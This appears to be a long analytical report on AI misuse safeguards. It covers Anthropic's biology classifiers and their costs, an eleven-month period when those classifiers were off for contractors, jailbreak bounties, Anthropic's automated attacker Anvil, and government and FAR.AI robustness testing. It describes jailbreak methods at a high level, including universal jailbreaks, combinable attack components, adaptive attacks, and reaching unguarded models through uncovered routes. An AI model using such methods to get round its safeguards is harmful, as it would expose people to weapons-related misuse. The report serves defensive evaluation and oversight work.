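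L = λ · L_text − Σ [ y · log(p_k) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p_k) ], summed over k = 1 to T

L_text measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of this term. The sum penalises a wrong estimate at every token. In a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, while an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The classifier therefore learns to recognise a harmful answer as early as it can.

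In use, however, a single high estimate permanently ends an answer. The researchers therefore replaced p_k during training with the highest estimate up to that point. Under this rule, a false alarm early in a harmless answer adds to the penalty at every later token. They phased the rule in over the first three-quarters of training because using it from the start could make training unstable.

The cheaper system that Cunningham and colleagues described a year later handles false alarms differently. Its smallest classifiers average their scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word cannot flag a harmless answer.

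### What they block and what they cost

The first prototype Sharma's team built was too strict to sell. Participants in a bounty spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The team expanded the list of permitted content, used smaller models as classifiers and reset the thresholds. The table shows how the trade-off between robustness and refusals changed from there.

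| System | Weapons covered | Legitimate and other traffic refused | Added computing cost | Result when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | About 44% | Higher than the next version, because the classifiers were larger | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, early 2025 | Chemical | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% | Blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, against 14% without classifiers |
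| Classifier that judges each answer with its prompt | CBRN | Set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats | About 50% more than the older pair of classifiers | 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries |
| Production-grade system, January 2026 | CBRN | 0.05% | Less than a fortieth of the row above | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours |

The 95% figure comes from software-generated attacks, including types absent from the classifiers' training data, so it does not measure how often a determined expert would fail. The researchers also estimated the value of partial protection. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of making a weapon, matching the best result by any participant in the bounty. The chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that success at one step does not affect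 the chance of success at the next, and a good jailbreak tends to work again.

The evidence that the later designs are harder to break is reasonable but rests on few cases. In a comparison by Cunningham's team, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers. They found two in 226,000 queries to the classifier that replaced it, compared with about four expected at the old rate, but that difference could easily be luck. The evidence is better for a two-stage version that uses less compute, where testers found five in 569,000 queries, compared with about 11 expected at the old rate. Experts working outside the bounty still found universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

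The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it rests on only 19 extra refusals. Because it is an average over all users, it also hides a much larger effect on scientists. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, and when Anthropic retrained a classifier against newly reported jailbreaks, the share of advanced biology questions it wrongly blocked in a test set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules behind that model's biology classifier in 2026 so that it would block fewer harmless requests.

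The fortyfold saving is relative to the most expensive design, and would be about 27-fold relative to the older pair of classifiers. The 23.7% figure describes a research system that guarded against chemical weapons. For the biological classifiers on Opus 4, Anthropic said only that the added cost was moderate. Amodei's later figure of close to 5% of the cost of running some models is the better guide to what the company pays.

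Even so, these are the best public figures on how much a company will give up to prevent a harm that seldom makes the news. It did make the news in September 2026, when CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that the company had blocked scientists whose requests could have supported biological weapons work. But that was 16 months after the classifiers went live, so the coverage cannot explain why Anthropic built them.

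### What is known about other categories

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the new ASL-3 measures were not meant to address problems unrelated to CBRN. Other misuse, such as fraud and harassment, stayed under the older standard, which relies on training the model to refuse and on automatically detecting abuse.

Refusal training alone is a weak defence against someone trying to get round it. In the test of the improved chemical classifiers, 86% of the automated jailbreaks worked on a Claude model that had only this training, and fewer than 5% worked once the classifiers were on. The test used questions about chemical weapons, so it doesn't measure how Claude would handle a request for a phishing email. But it suggests that a category without a dedicated classifier is much easier to exploit, which fits the gap Davies reported between biological and other requests.

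For everyday harms, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers tests of child safety, political bias and the model's handling of requests that break the rules. A good score can show that the model behaves well, but not how much computing power or staff time that took, so it cannot be compared with the 5% for biology.

Anthropic seems to have concentrated on biology when it built filters that block conversations as they happen, while its investigators pursued a much wider range of abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) devotes about 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to cyber operations, 10 to biological misuse and 4 to scams and fraud. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and page counts are a crude measure of work, but they indicate that its investigators did not spend most of their time on biology.

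### Eleven months without classifiers

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025, when ASL-3 began, until April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

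The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so conversations that the classifiers would have flagged never reached a reviewer. The security blog ai.rud.is argues in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that a failure that hides itself this way is not minor, whatever its outcome.

Anthropic vetted customers by hand before exempting them from the classifiers. The contractors were exempt without this vetting. Outside vendors had screened them, but many of those vendors had no process that could keep out the kind of person the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic conceded that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

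After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have been used for either good or harm.

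This is fairly reassuring, but staff read only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the result depends on how much it missed. Anthropic also thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, because most conversations were short and building a weapon would take weeks of help. That argument is weaker than the review, because contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, and someone who wanted weeks of help could have come back for many short conversations.

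The gap is more damaging to Anthropic's claims about coverage. In its May 2025 safeguards report, the company committed to keeping an inventory of where its models ran and testing whether protections were consistent across products. It also wrote that it would consider a period without working output classifiers somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak in circulation, and that it expected such periods to be rare. On the contractor platforms, such a period lasted eleven months. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, but did not consider those platforms in it. The company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

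All the published success rates are for traffic on which the classifiers were running. The public's protection also depends on the share of traffic covered, which Anthropic had measured far less carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that the person had found a route without them rather than a jailbreak. The same report describes contractors who used a stolen key to reach a more capable model, also without biological classifiers, for about two weeks. Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

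Work on a better classifier shows up in papers and test scores, while checking that every platform has it switched on is duller and brings little credit. Anthropic found this failure only after most of a year. Other developers may have similar gaps, and Anthropic said it disclosed its own partly so that they would check.

### Did the frameworks force the work?

In a February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped its policy would be a "forcing function", speeding up work on safeguards by making them a condition of launching a model. It judged that this had succeeded, and said it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3. Anthropic also acknowledged that other hopes for the policy had failed, such as creating agreement about when models become dangerous, which makes its claim of success more believable. But it was assessing its own policy while explaining why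 it was replacing parts of it, so it had good reason to point to a success.

The chronology suggests that the policy set a deadline for work already under way. Anthropic's biology filters were older than the policy, but the classifiers, slower monitoring and rapid repair of jailbreaks that the company had planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 were all in place when Opus 4 came out.

The best evidence that the threshold mattered is Anthropic's different treatment of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It released both models at once, under the same leaders and commercial pressures, but applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4, whose test results it could not dismiss. General concern about biology or a wish for good publicity would have been reasons to apply ASL-3 to both, while the threshold explains why only Opus 4 received it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a company with no framework might also have reserved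 an expensive safeguard for its strongest model.

There are other reasons to discount the policy's role besides Amodei's statement that the company pays for the classifiers out of conviction. Caution brought some good publicity. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, TIME had a story about the ASL-3 decision ready before the launch. Such frameworks are also voluntary, as the post stresses. Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before the launch, which shows how easily a company can adjust a rule it is about to apply.

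Mowshowitz expects companies to treat thresholds this way in general. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he thinks the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. On this view, the decision depends mostly on the judgement of the people in charge, and the written rule mainly gives them a procedure and a date.

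The effect of OpenAI's framework is even harder to isolate. OpenAI had the required safeguards ready when it released the agent. But Anthropic had set a public example two months earlier, and a company that then released a comparable model without biological safeguards would have looked careless. Anthropic counts this kind of influence among its policy's successes, noting that some other companies have built similar classifiers. If Anthropic is right, its framework partly explains OpenAI's decision.

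The rule did not have to overcome much resistance in either case. Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 to its operations as reasonable, and it kept selling Opus 4 throughout. But it has warned that one company acting alone may not be able to afford the safeguards for more capable models.

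## Paying outsiders to break biological and cyber safeguards, 2024 to 2026

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws. A jailbreak bounty pays them to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic listed a bug bounty alongside classifiers, monitoring and access controls in its plan for the ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4. When OpenAI opened a bounty for ordinary security flaws in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. By July 2026 it was offering $50,000 for one such issue, a universal jailbreak for biology.

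### How a jailbreak bounty works

The company picks a model, a subject and a short list of questions that the model should refuse. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical threats for ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 to the first participant to get all ten answered with a single jailbreaking prompt, starting from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several different prompts.

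The one-prompt rule makes the bounty a test for universal jailbreaks, which people can share with others who could not write one themselves. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. This made the test more realistic, because an attacker who gets flagged may lose their account.

Anthropic gives participants eight questions. To separate useful answers from vague ones, a language model grades each answer against a rubric, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of a model without safeguards. Anthropic's published figures for hours spent are less reliable, because participants report their own time. Some participants may also have been using their access for something other than attacking the model, so Cunningham's team counted queries only from those who had more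 than 5% of their queries blocked.

Both companies choose who may take part and require a non-disclosure agreement. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked applicants for experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and for a 150-word plan. Its agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. These restrictions make sense because the company is inviting strangers to extract weapons information, and a working universal jailbreak would be dangerous to publish.

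The questions these programmes set determine what outsiders work on. A participant who finds a reliable way to make the same model write fraud scripts or harassment earns nothing from them. The programmes have also narrowed their subject as the prizes have grown.

| Start | What participants attacked | Subject | Top prize for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's unreleased classifiers | CBRN and cyber | $15,000 |
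| May 2025 | Anthropic's updated classifiers, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CBRN | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| By mid-2026 | Anthropic's classifiers | Biology | $35,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex Desktop application only | Biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models | Biology | $50,000 |

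In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* listed both cyber misuse and CBRN weapons as in scope. But the prototype that participants later attacked guarded only against CBRN, and the May 2025 programme left cyber out. A separate programme for cyber jailbreaks followed in 2026, along with a scale for rating them.

### What the programmes found

The 3,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks on Anthropic's prototype classifiers came from its first programme, to which it invited 405 people. The classifiers did worse in a public challenge in February 2025, which Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other companies. Over a week, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trying to pass eight levels of CBRN questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put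 AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams passed all eight and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two needed several separate jailbreaks.

Anthropic (2025) tied its next programme to ASL-3. Participants tested the updated classifiers before any customer used them. The programme ran until May 18, four days before Anthropic released Opus 4, so a serious finding could still have affected the launch. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty for that model. OpenAI opened its bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 after releasing the products. Testing of ChatGPT agent began 12 days after its launch, so the bounty could lead to repairs but could not delay the release.

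OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five and dropped the separate $10,000 prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a standing private programme and doubled the main prize. It announced each new round without saying whether anyone had won the previous one.

Bounty participants were finding less by 2026, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report on Anthropic's research by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a bounty whose participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

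### How the prizes compare

OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for the worst ordinary security flaws, nearly three and a half times its prize for a universal biological jailbreak. The total includes a base payment of $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, plus bonuses, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). But the base payment for other critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT is at most $30,000, which is less than the biological prize. OpenAI also has to compete with other buyers of security flaws, including criminals, so the difference in price is weak evidence that it cares less about biology.

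The largest sum on offer in autumn 2026 was $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through text they come across while working, a problem unrelated to weapons. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests models for the leading AI companies, ran the contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. The $300,000 was a pool for many winners, so it is not directly comparable to a single $50,000 prize. Companies have a commercial reason to fund this work, because a hijacked agent harms the customer who is paying for it.

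Bounties pay little for other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's general Safety Bug Bounty, which mostly concerns agents, pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Quinn. A universal jailbreak for biology pays several times that. The general programme excludes jailbreaks that merely produce forbidden content. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Google's programme excludes them too. A universal jailbreak for hate speech would therefore earn nothing from either programme.

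### An automated system beats the bounty

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding more substantial weaknesses through its own testing than through its bounty. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the company might in future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could represent. Anthropic met the goal in October, almost three months early, with a system called Anvil, in which many copies of Claude attack a protected model in parallel and adjust to its replies.

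Anthropic compared Anvil with bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. It used the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, for 24 pairings of question and classifier. Anthropic reported that Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human entry in 23 pairings and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

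The comparison was not entirely even, because Anthropic built Anvil and also ran and judged the contest. The 24 pairings reuse eight questions, so they are not independent trials. Anvil also has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which would be a large advantage if bounty participants could not see them. But 23 wins and no losses is a wide margin, and Anvil also did well in cyber tests. Two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic set, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

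These results weaken the evidence from human testing that companies often cite. If people attack a classifier for 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, it is clearly hard for them to break, but a capable automated attacker may still break it within two days. Few outsiders could copy Anvil by simply using Claude, because Claude's own safeguards blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions when Anthropic left them on for the attacking model. An attacker would need a comparably strong model without such safeguards.

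Bounties still have some use. Anthropic sorted samples of the human and automated attacks into 54 kinds of strategy. Both people and Anvil had found 30, Anvil alone had found six, and people alone had found 18. 智东西 adds that the strategies unique to people had a median score of 0.38, against 0.65 for those unique to Anvil, so most of what Anvil missed was less effective. But Anvil missed a third of the known strategies, which is a lot, and a weak strategy may matter more after engineers have blocked the strong ones. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from, and could take these from bounty reports.

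Another reason to keep people involved is that the classifiers and Anvil may share blind spots, because the classifiers learn from examples that a language model wrote and Anvil is made of copies of Claude. Someone who thinks differently could find those blind spots. Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Anvil may also extend testing to more areas than bounties did. Anthropic used it for biology and cyber, and also to improve the classifiers that stop users from extracting the hidden reasoning Claude does before it answers, which mostly protects Anthropic's product. A company with such a tool can use it to test safeguards against fraud or harassment without recruiting new specialists, though it would still have to write the questions and decide that the work was worth the computing power.

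### Do bounties move effort or follow it?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* supports bounties in principle but objects to how companies run them. It criticizes their scope as too narrow, citing the GPT-5.5 bounty, which covered one application for about three months. A jailbreak that worked only in ordinary ChatGPT would not have qualified. Bounties that test a product also miss failures elsewhere in a company, such as the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors.

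The author also wants larger rewards for the most dangerous findings. A rough calculation supports this. Someone who works 430 hours for a one-in-ten chance at Anthropic's $35,000 has an expected pay of about $8 an hour, and skilled testers can earn more elsewhere. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models had shrunk as the work became more technical.

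Secrecy is the most serious of these objections. According to the post, OpenAI's general safety programme had rewarded only six reports, recently paying $250 on average, and outsiders could not tell whether the products were robust or the company was rejecting valid reports. The secrecy agreements on biological jailbreaks are much better justified, but they need not cover everything. A company could publish how many reports it received, how many it accepted, what it paid and how long each repair took without helping an attacker. HackerOne published some of these figures for the February 2025 challenge.

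The argument for bounties is that they cost little and reveal faults a company can act on. Anthropic paid $55,000 in that challenge, or about 18 cents per exchange, and got at least one universal jailbreak to study. OpenAI's 2023 objection is also weaker now. A company may not be able to correct a model's general behaviour after one report, but it can retrain a separate classifier on the reported jailbreak. Anthropic does this, although it means that more of biologists' legitimate requests are refused.

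That reply also explains why bounties tend to come after a company has invested in safeguards. To run one, a company needs a classifier to retrain, specialists to write the questions, a grading method and staff to check the entries. Anthropic had already built its new safeguards when it opened the August 2024 programme, and OpenAI opened its first biological bounty on the day it first treated a model as High in biology. Under their safety frameworks, both companies also needed evidence that their safeguards worked, which the bounties could provide.

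Comparisons between companies support the same conclusion. In August 2026 *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for such jailbreaks and Google's public programme does not, but bounties may not explain the difference. Gray Swan's chief executive recalls that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were already among the hardest to break in September 2024, when Anthropic's first universal-jailbreak programme had barely started, and says that the two companies had put much more money and attention into their safeguards.

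Bounties take some time that outside researchers would otherwise spend on other faults, but the amount is small. Anthropic's reported totals of 3,000, 1,700 and 430 hours add up to about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, spread over more than two years and many participants. The prizes also cost very little compared with running biological classifiers. The bounties probably improved those classifiers, but Anthropic and OpenAI had decided to protect against biological misuse before they offered the prizes.

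## Government and independent testers measure company safeguards, 2023 to 2026

A company that runs a jailbreak bounty picks the questions and decides how much of the result to publish. Outside groups also test companies' safeguards, mainly two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and non-profits such as FAR.AI in Berkeley, California. Their results are the best public evidence of where companies put their effort, because these groups compare how hard models are to break across types of request, companies and dates.

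### What the two institutes can do

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. Some of its staff measure what models can do, including whether they help novices write laboratory protocols. Others pose as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in a government building on London's Parliament Square trying to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot.

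The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Companies often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions helps officials learn what a model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards, but they need a different test to learn how hard the safeguards are to get past.

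Neither body can demand access to a model or block its release. Companies cooperate voluntarily and get expert testing and some official goodwill in return. The wider US government has other ways to intervene, as it did over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### New names and remits in 2025

Both bodies began as AI safety institutes. In February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute that June and shifted its focus toward national security. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Combating Terrorism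 Center's *Guardrails Under Test* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the subjects of the centre's agreements.

There is only weak evidence that Britain moved public money from bias and misinformation to weapons and cyberattacks. Its institute was already testing models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities in May 2024, nine months before it changed its name to the AI Security Institute. Since the change, it has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, why they flatter users, and how to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It has also studied fraud. These publications show that the institute kept working on such subjects, but they don't show how it divided its budget.

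The US government's choice of subject is easier to see. The centre's first joint benchmark with Scale AI covers chemistry because officials asked for it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the centre's narrower remit doesn't prove that it previously spent much on other subjects, and no public figures show whether it did.

### How long experts took to break each model

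In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute measured safeguards by how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The table combines the institute's figures with those from Davies's talk the same month.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) | About 40 |
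| Recent models from different companies, tested on biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| One model, tested on different kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 30 |

The testers bypassed the safeguards of the older model in the top row using a weakness that was already public. They had to develop their own jailbreak for the newer model, and they expect a novice would need far longer than they did.

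Davies calls expert time a rough measure. The comparisons involve only a few models, which the institute does not name, and the times depend on who is attacking. Davies also says his team has found more sophisticated attacks each time companies improved their defences. If the testers were more skilled when they attacked the newer model, the fortyfold increase understates how much the safeguards improved.

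The institute still found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Even within a single category of misuse, it found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

The institute tested whether more capable models are harder to trick by plotting models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against how well they resisted attacks. A straight-line relationship between the two accounted for 9.7% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3), so more capable models were only slightly more robust.

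The data came from a public contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this testing involved 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The attacks covered many kinds of malicious request, so the result reflects general robustness and may not hold for biology alone.

### Was it effort, or is biology easier to defend?

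The gap between five hours and ten minutes is the most direct public evidence that companies gave biological misuse a larger share of their effort. Both times come from the same model, so differences in general ability cannot explain the gap. Davies attributes it to dedicated investment, and he is well placed to judge because his team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers. In 2024, *HarmBench* had found most categories about equally easy to attack.

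Another explanation is that misuse may be easier to block in areas with few benign uses, as the institute pointed out. If so, an hour of engineering adds more protection in biology than elsewhere, and the thirtyfold gap exaggerates the difference in effort.

Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, gives this explanation some support. Scale tested about 30 models on 600 questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop reports that the models answered most questions even when they recognised the possible harm, and were no more likely to refuse when they judged the risk high and the benefit low. Answering an ambiguous question is often right, so these results don't show that the models' safeguards failed. They suggest that safeguards work less selectively where harmless and harmful uses overlap.

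But the shortage of benign uses cannot explain the other two rows of the table. Robustness to biological requests rose about fortyfold between models released six months apart, and the legitimate uses of biology hardly changed in that time. Robustness to the same kind of request also differed tenfold between companies. The institute says such differences between systems usually depend on how much effort and resource a company has put into its defences, and which systems it chooses to protect with its best techniques. So effort probably explains much of the gap within a single model too, though nobody has measured how much.

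The evidence supports a change in how companies divided their effort, but it doesn't show that they took effort away from other safeguards. The newer figure of ten minutes for other harmful requests matches the time testers once needed for biology, which would fit biological safeguards improving while the rest stayed the same. However, the institute has published no earlier time for the other requests, so answers to them could have become somewhat harder or easier to extract. It also groups these requests together, so the average would not reveal whether a company had worked hard on child safety and neglected fraud.

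### FAR.AI puts a price on four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison that named the companies, which the institute had kept anonymous in its own. *AI Security Leaderboard* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company. FAR.AI tested the models in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

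The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which could be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They ran every attack on eight harmful requests in each area. Attacks that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 requests with the same pass mark, and those that passed were tested on all 72 requests for that area. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. Half of the requests were technical and had been reviewed by specialists, and half were more general but openly harmful.

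| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because a universal attack could exist even though 1,000 tries found none. If three in every 1,000 possible attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. FAR.AI used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much an attacker would probably have to spend before finding one. The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

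The ranking covers only attacks prepared in advance, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes the results as a floor. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust to a model's replies, which are more expensive but can be very effective against well-defended systems. Anthropic's Anvil, which works this way, broke later Claude models within hours. The tests also didn't cover fraud or harassment, so they can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI protect users from everyday harms better than Google does.

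In this comparison, having a safety framework was not enough to produce strong safeguards. Google DeepMind had a framework with a biological threshold, and both Google and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, yet their models' safeguards could be broken for under $300. FAR.AI attributes the stronger results at Anthropic and OpenAI to more than a year of work on layered defences. A framework may have helped to start that work.

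FAR.AI's results for successive versions of Grok also help to test whether biology is just easier to defend. Experts built ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they built about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Radiological and nuclear weapons also have few benign uses, and the specialists who reviewed FAR.AI's technical requests in that area agreed that the requests were clearly malicious. If a lack of benign uses made a category easy to defend, Grok should have improved there too. The pattern looks more like targeted work on biology.

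A flaw in the grading makes this less certain. FAR.AI used a language model to grade the answers. When checked against human graders, the model missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber. An attack that worked on every biological request might therefore score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The same grader did find ten such attacks on Grok 4.3, so the drop to zero probably reflects a real improvement. Comparisons between biology and the other areas are less reliable.

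### Models that anyone can download

Most of this work does not protect open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. The UK institute adds that developers cannot fix copies that people already have. Its testers got past the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on poorly defended closed models.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, were brittle against requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI then used a jailbroken copy of the model to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard, along with sample answers for grading. It chose open-weight models to rate how dangerous the requests were, because the closed models often refused.

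How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The UK institute found that the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. A joint test with the US centre found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models on cyber. These results do not cover biological ability, but if the lag there is similar, a classifier on a leading model gives defenders months rather than years.

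Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is more promising, because this protection stays with the weights when someone copies them. In October 2026 the institute reported tests of this approach on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering left other abilities largely intact and removed the abilities it targeted, but further training might restore them.

### What testing has changed

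Testers have the clearest effect when they report a fault and the company repairs it. The AI Security Institute says its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, some concerning CBRN weapons, and worked with both companies to reduce the risk. Both testers have an interest in showing they are useful. But they found these faults in products the companies had already tested, so without this testing the companies would probably have fixed some of the faults later or not at all.

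As with bounties, companies fix weaknesses in the subjects that testers choose, which strengthens a priority that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The two companies with the most robust models have worked with government testers for longer than Musk's company has, but testing alone does not explain their robustness, because companies that invest heavily in safeguards are also the most likely to invite people to attack them.

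Public rankings that name companies also put pressure on them by drawing press attention to a rare danger. Customers normally can't see that a biological safeguard is weak, but "$58 to jailbreak" is easy to quote in a headline. The UK institute gives up most of this pressure by keeping the models it tests anonymous, perhaps in exchange for access. FAR.AI gave the companies unredacted results before publication so they could improve their defences. It is too early to say whether Google has responded, and Grok's biology safeguards improved before the ranking was public.

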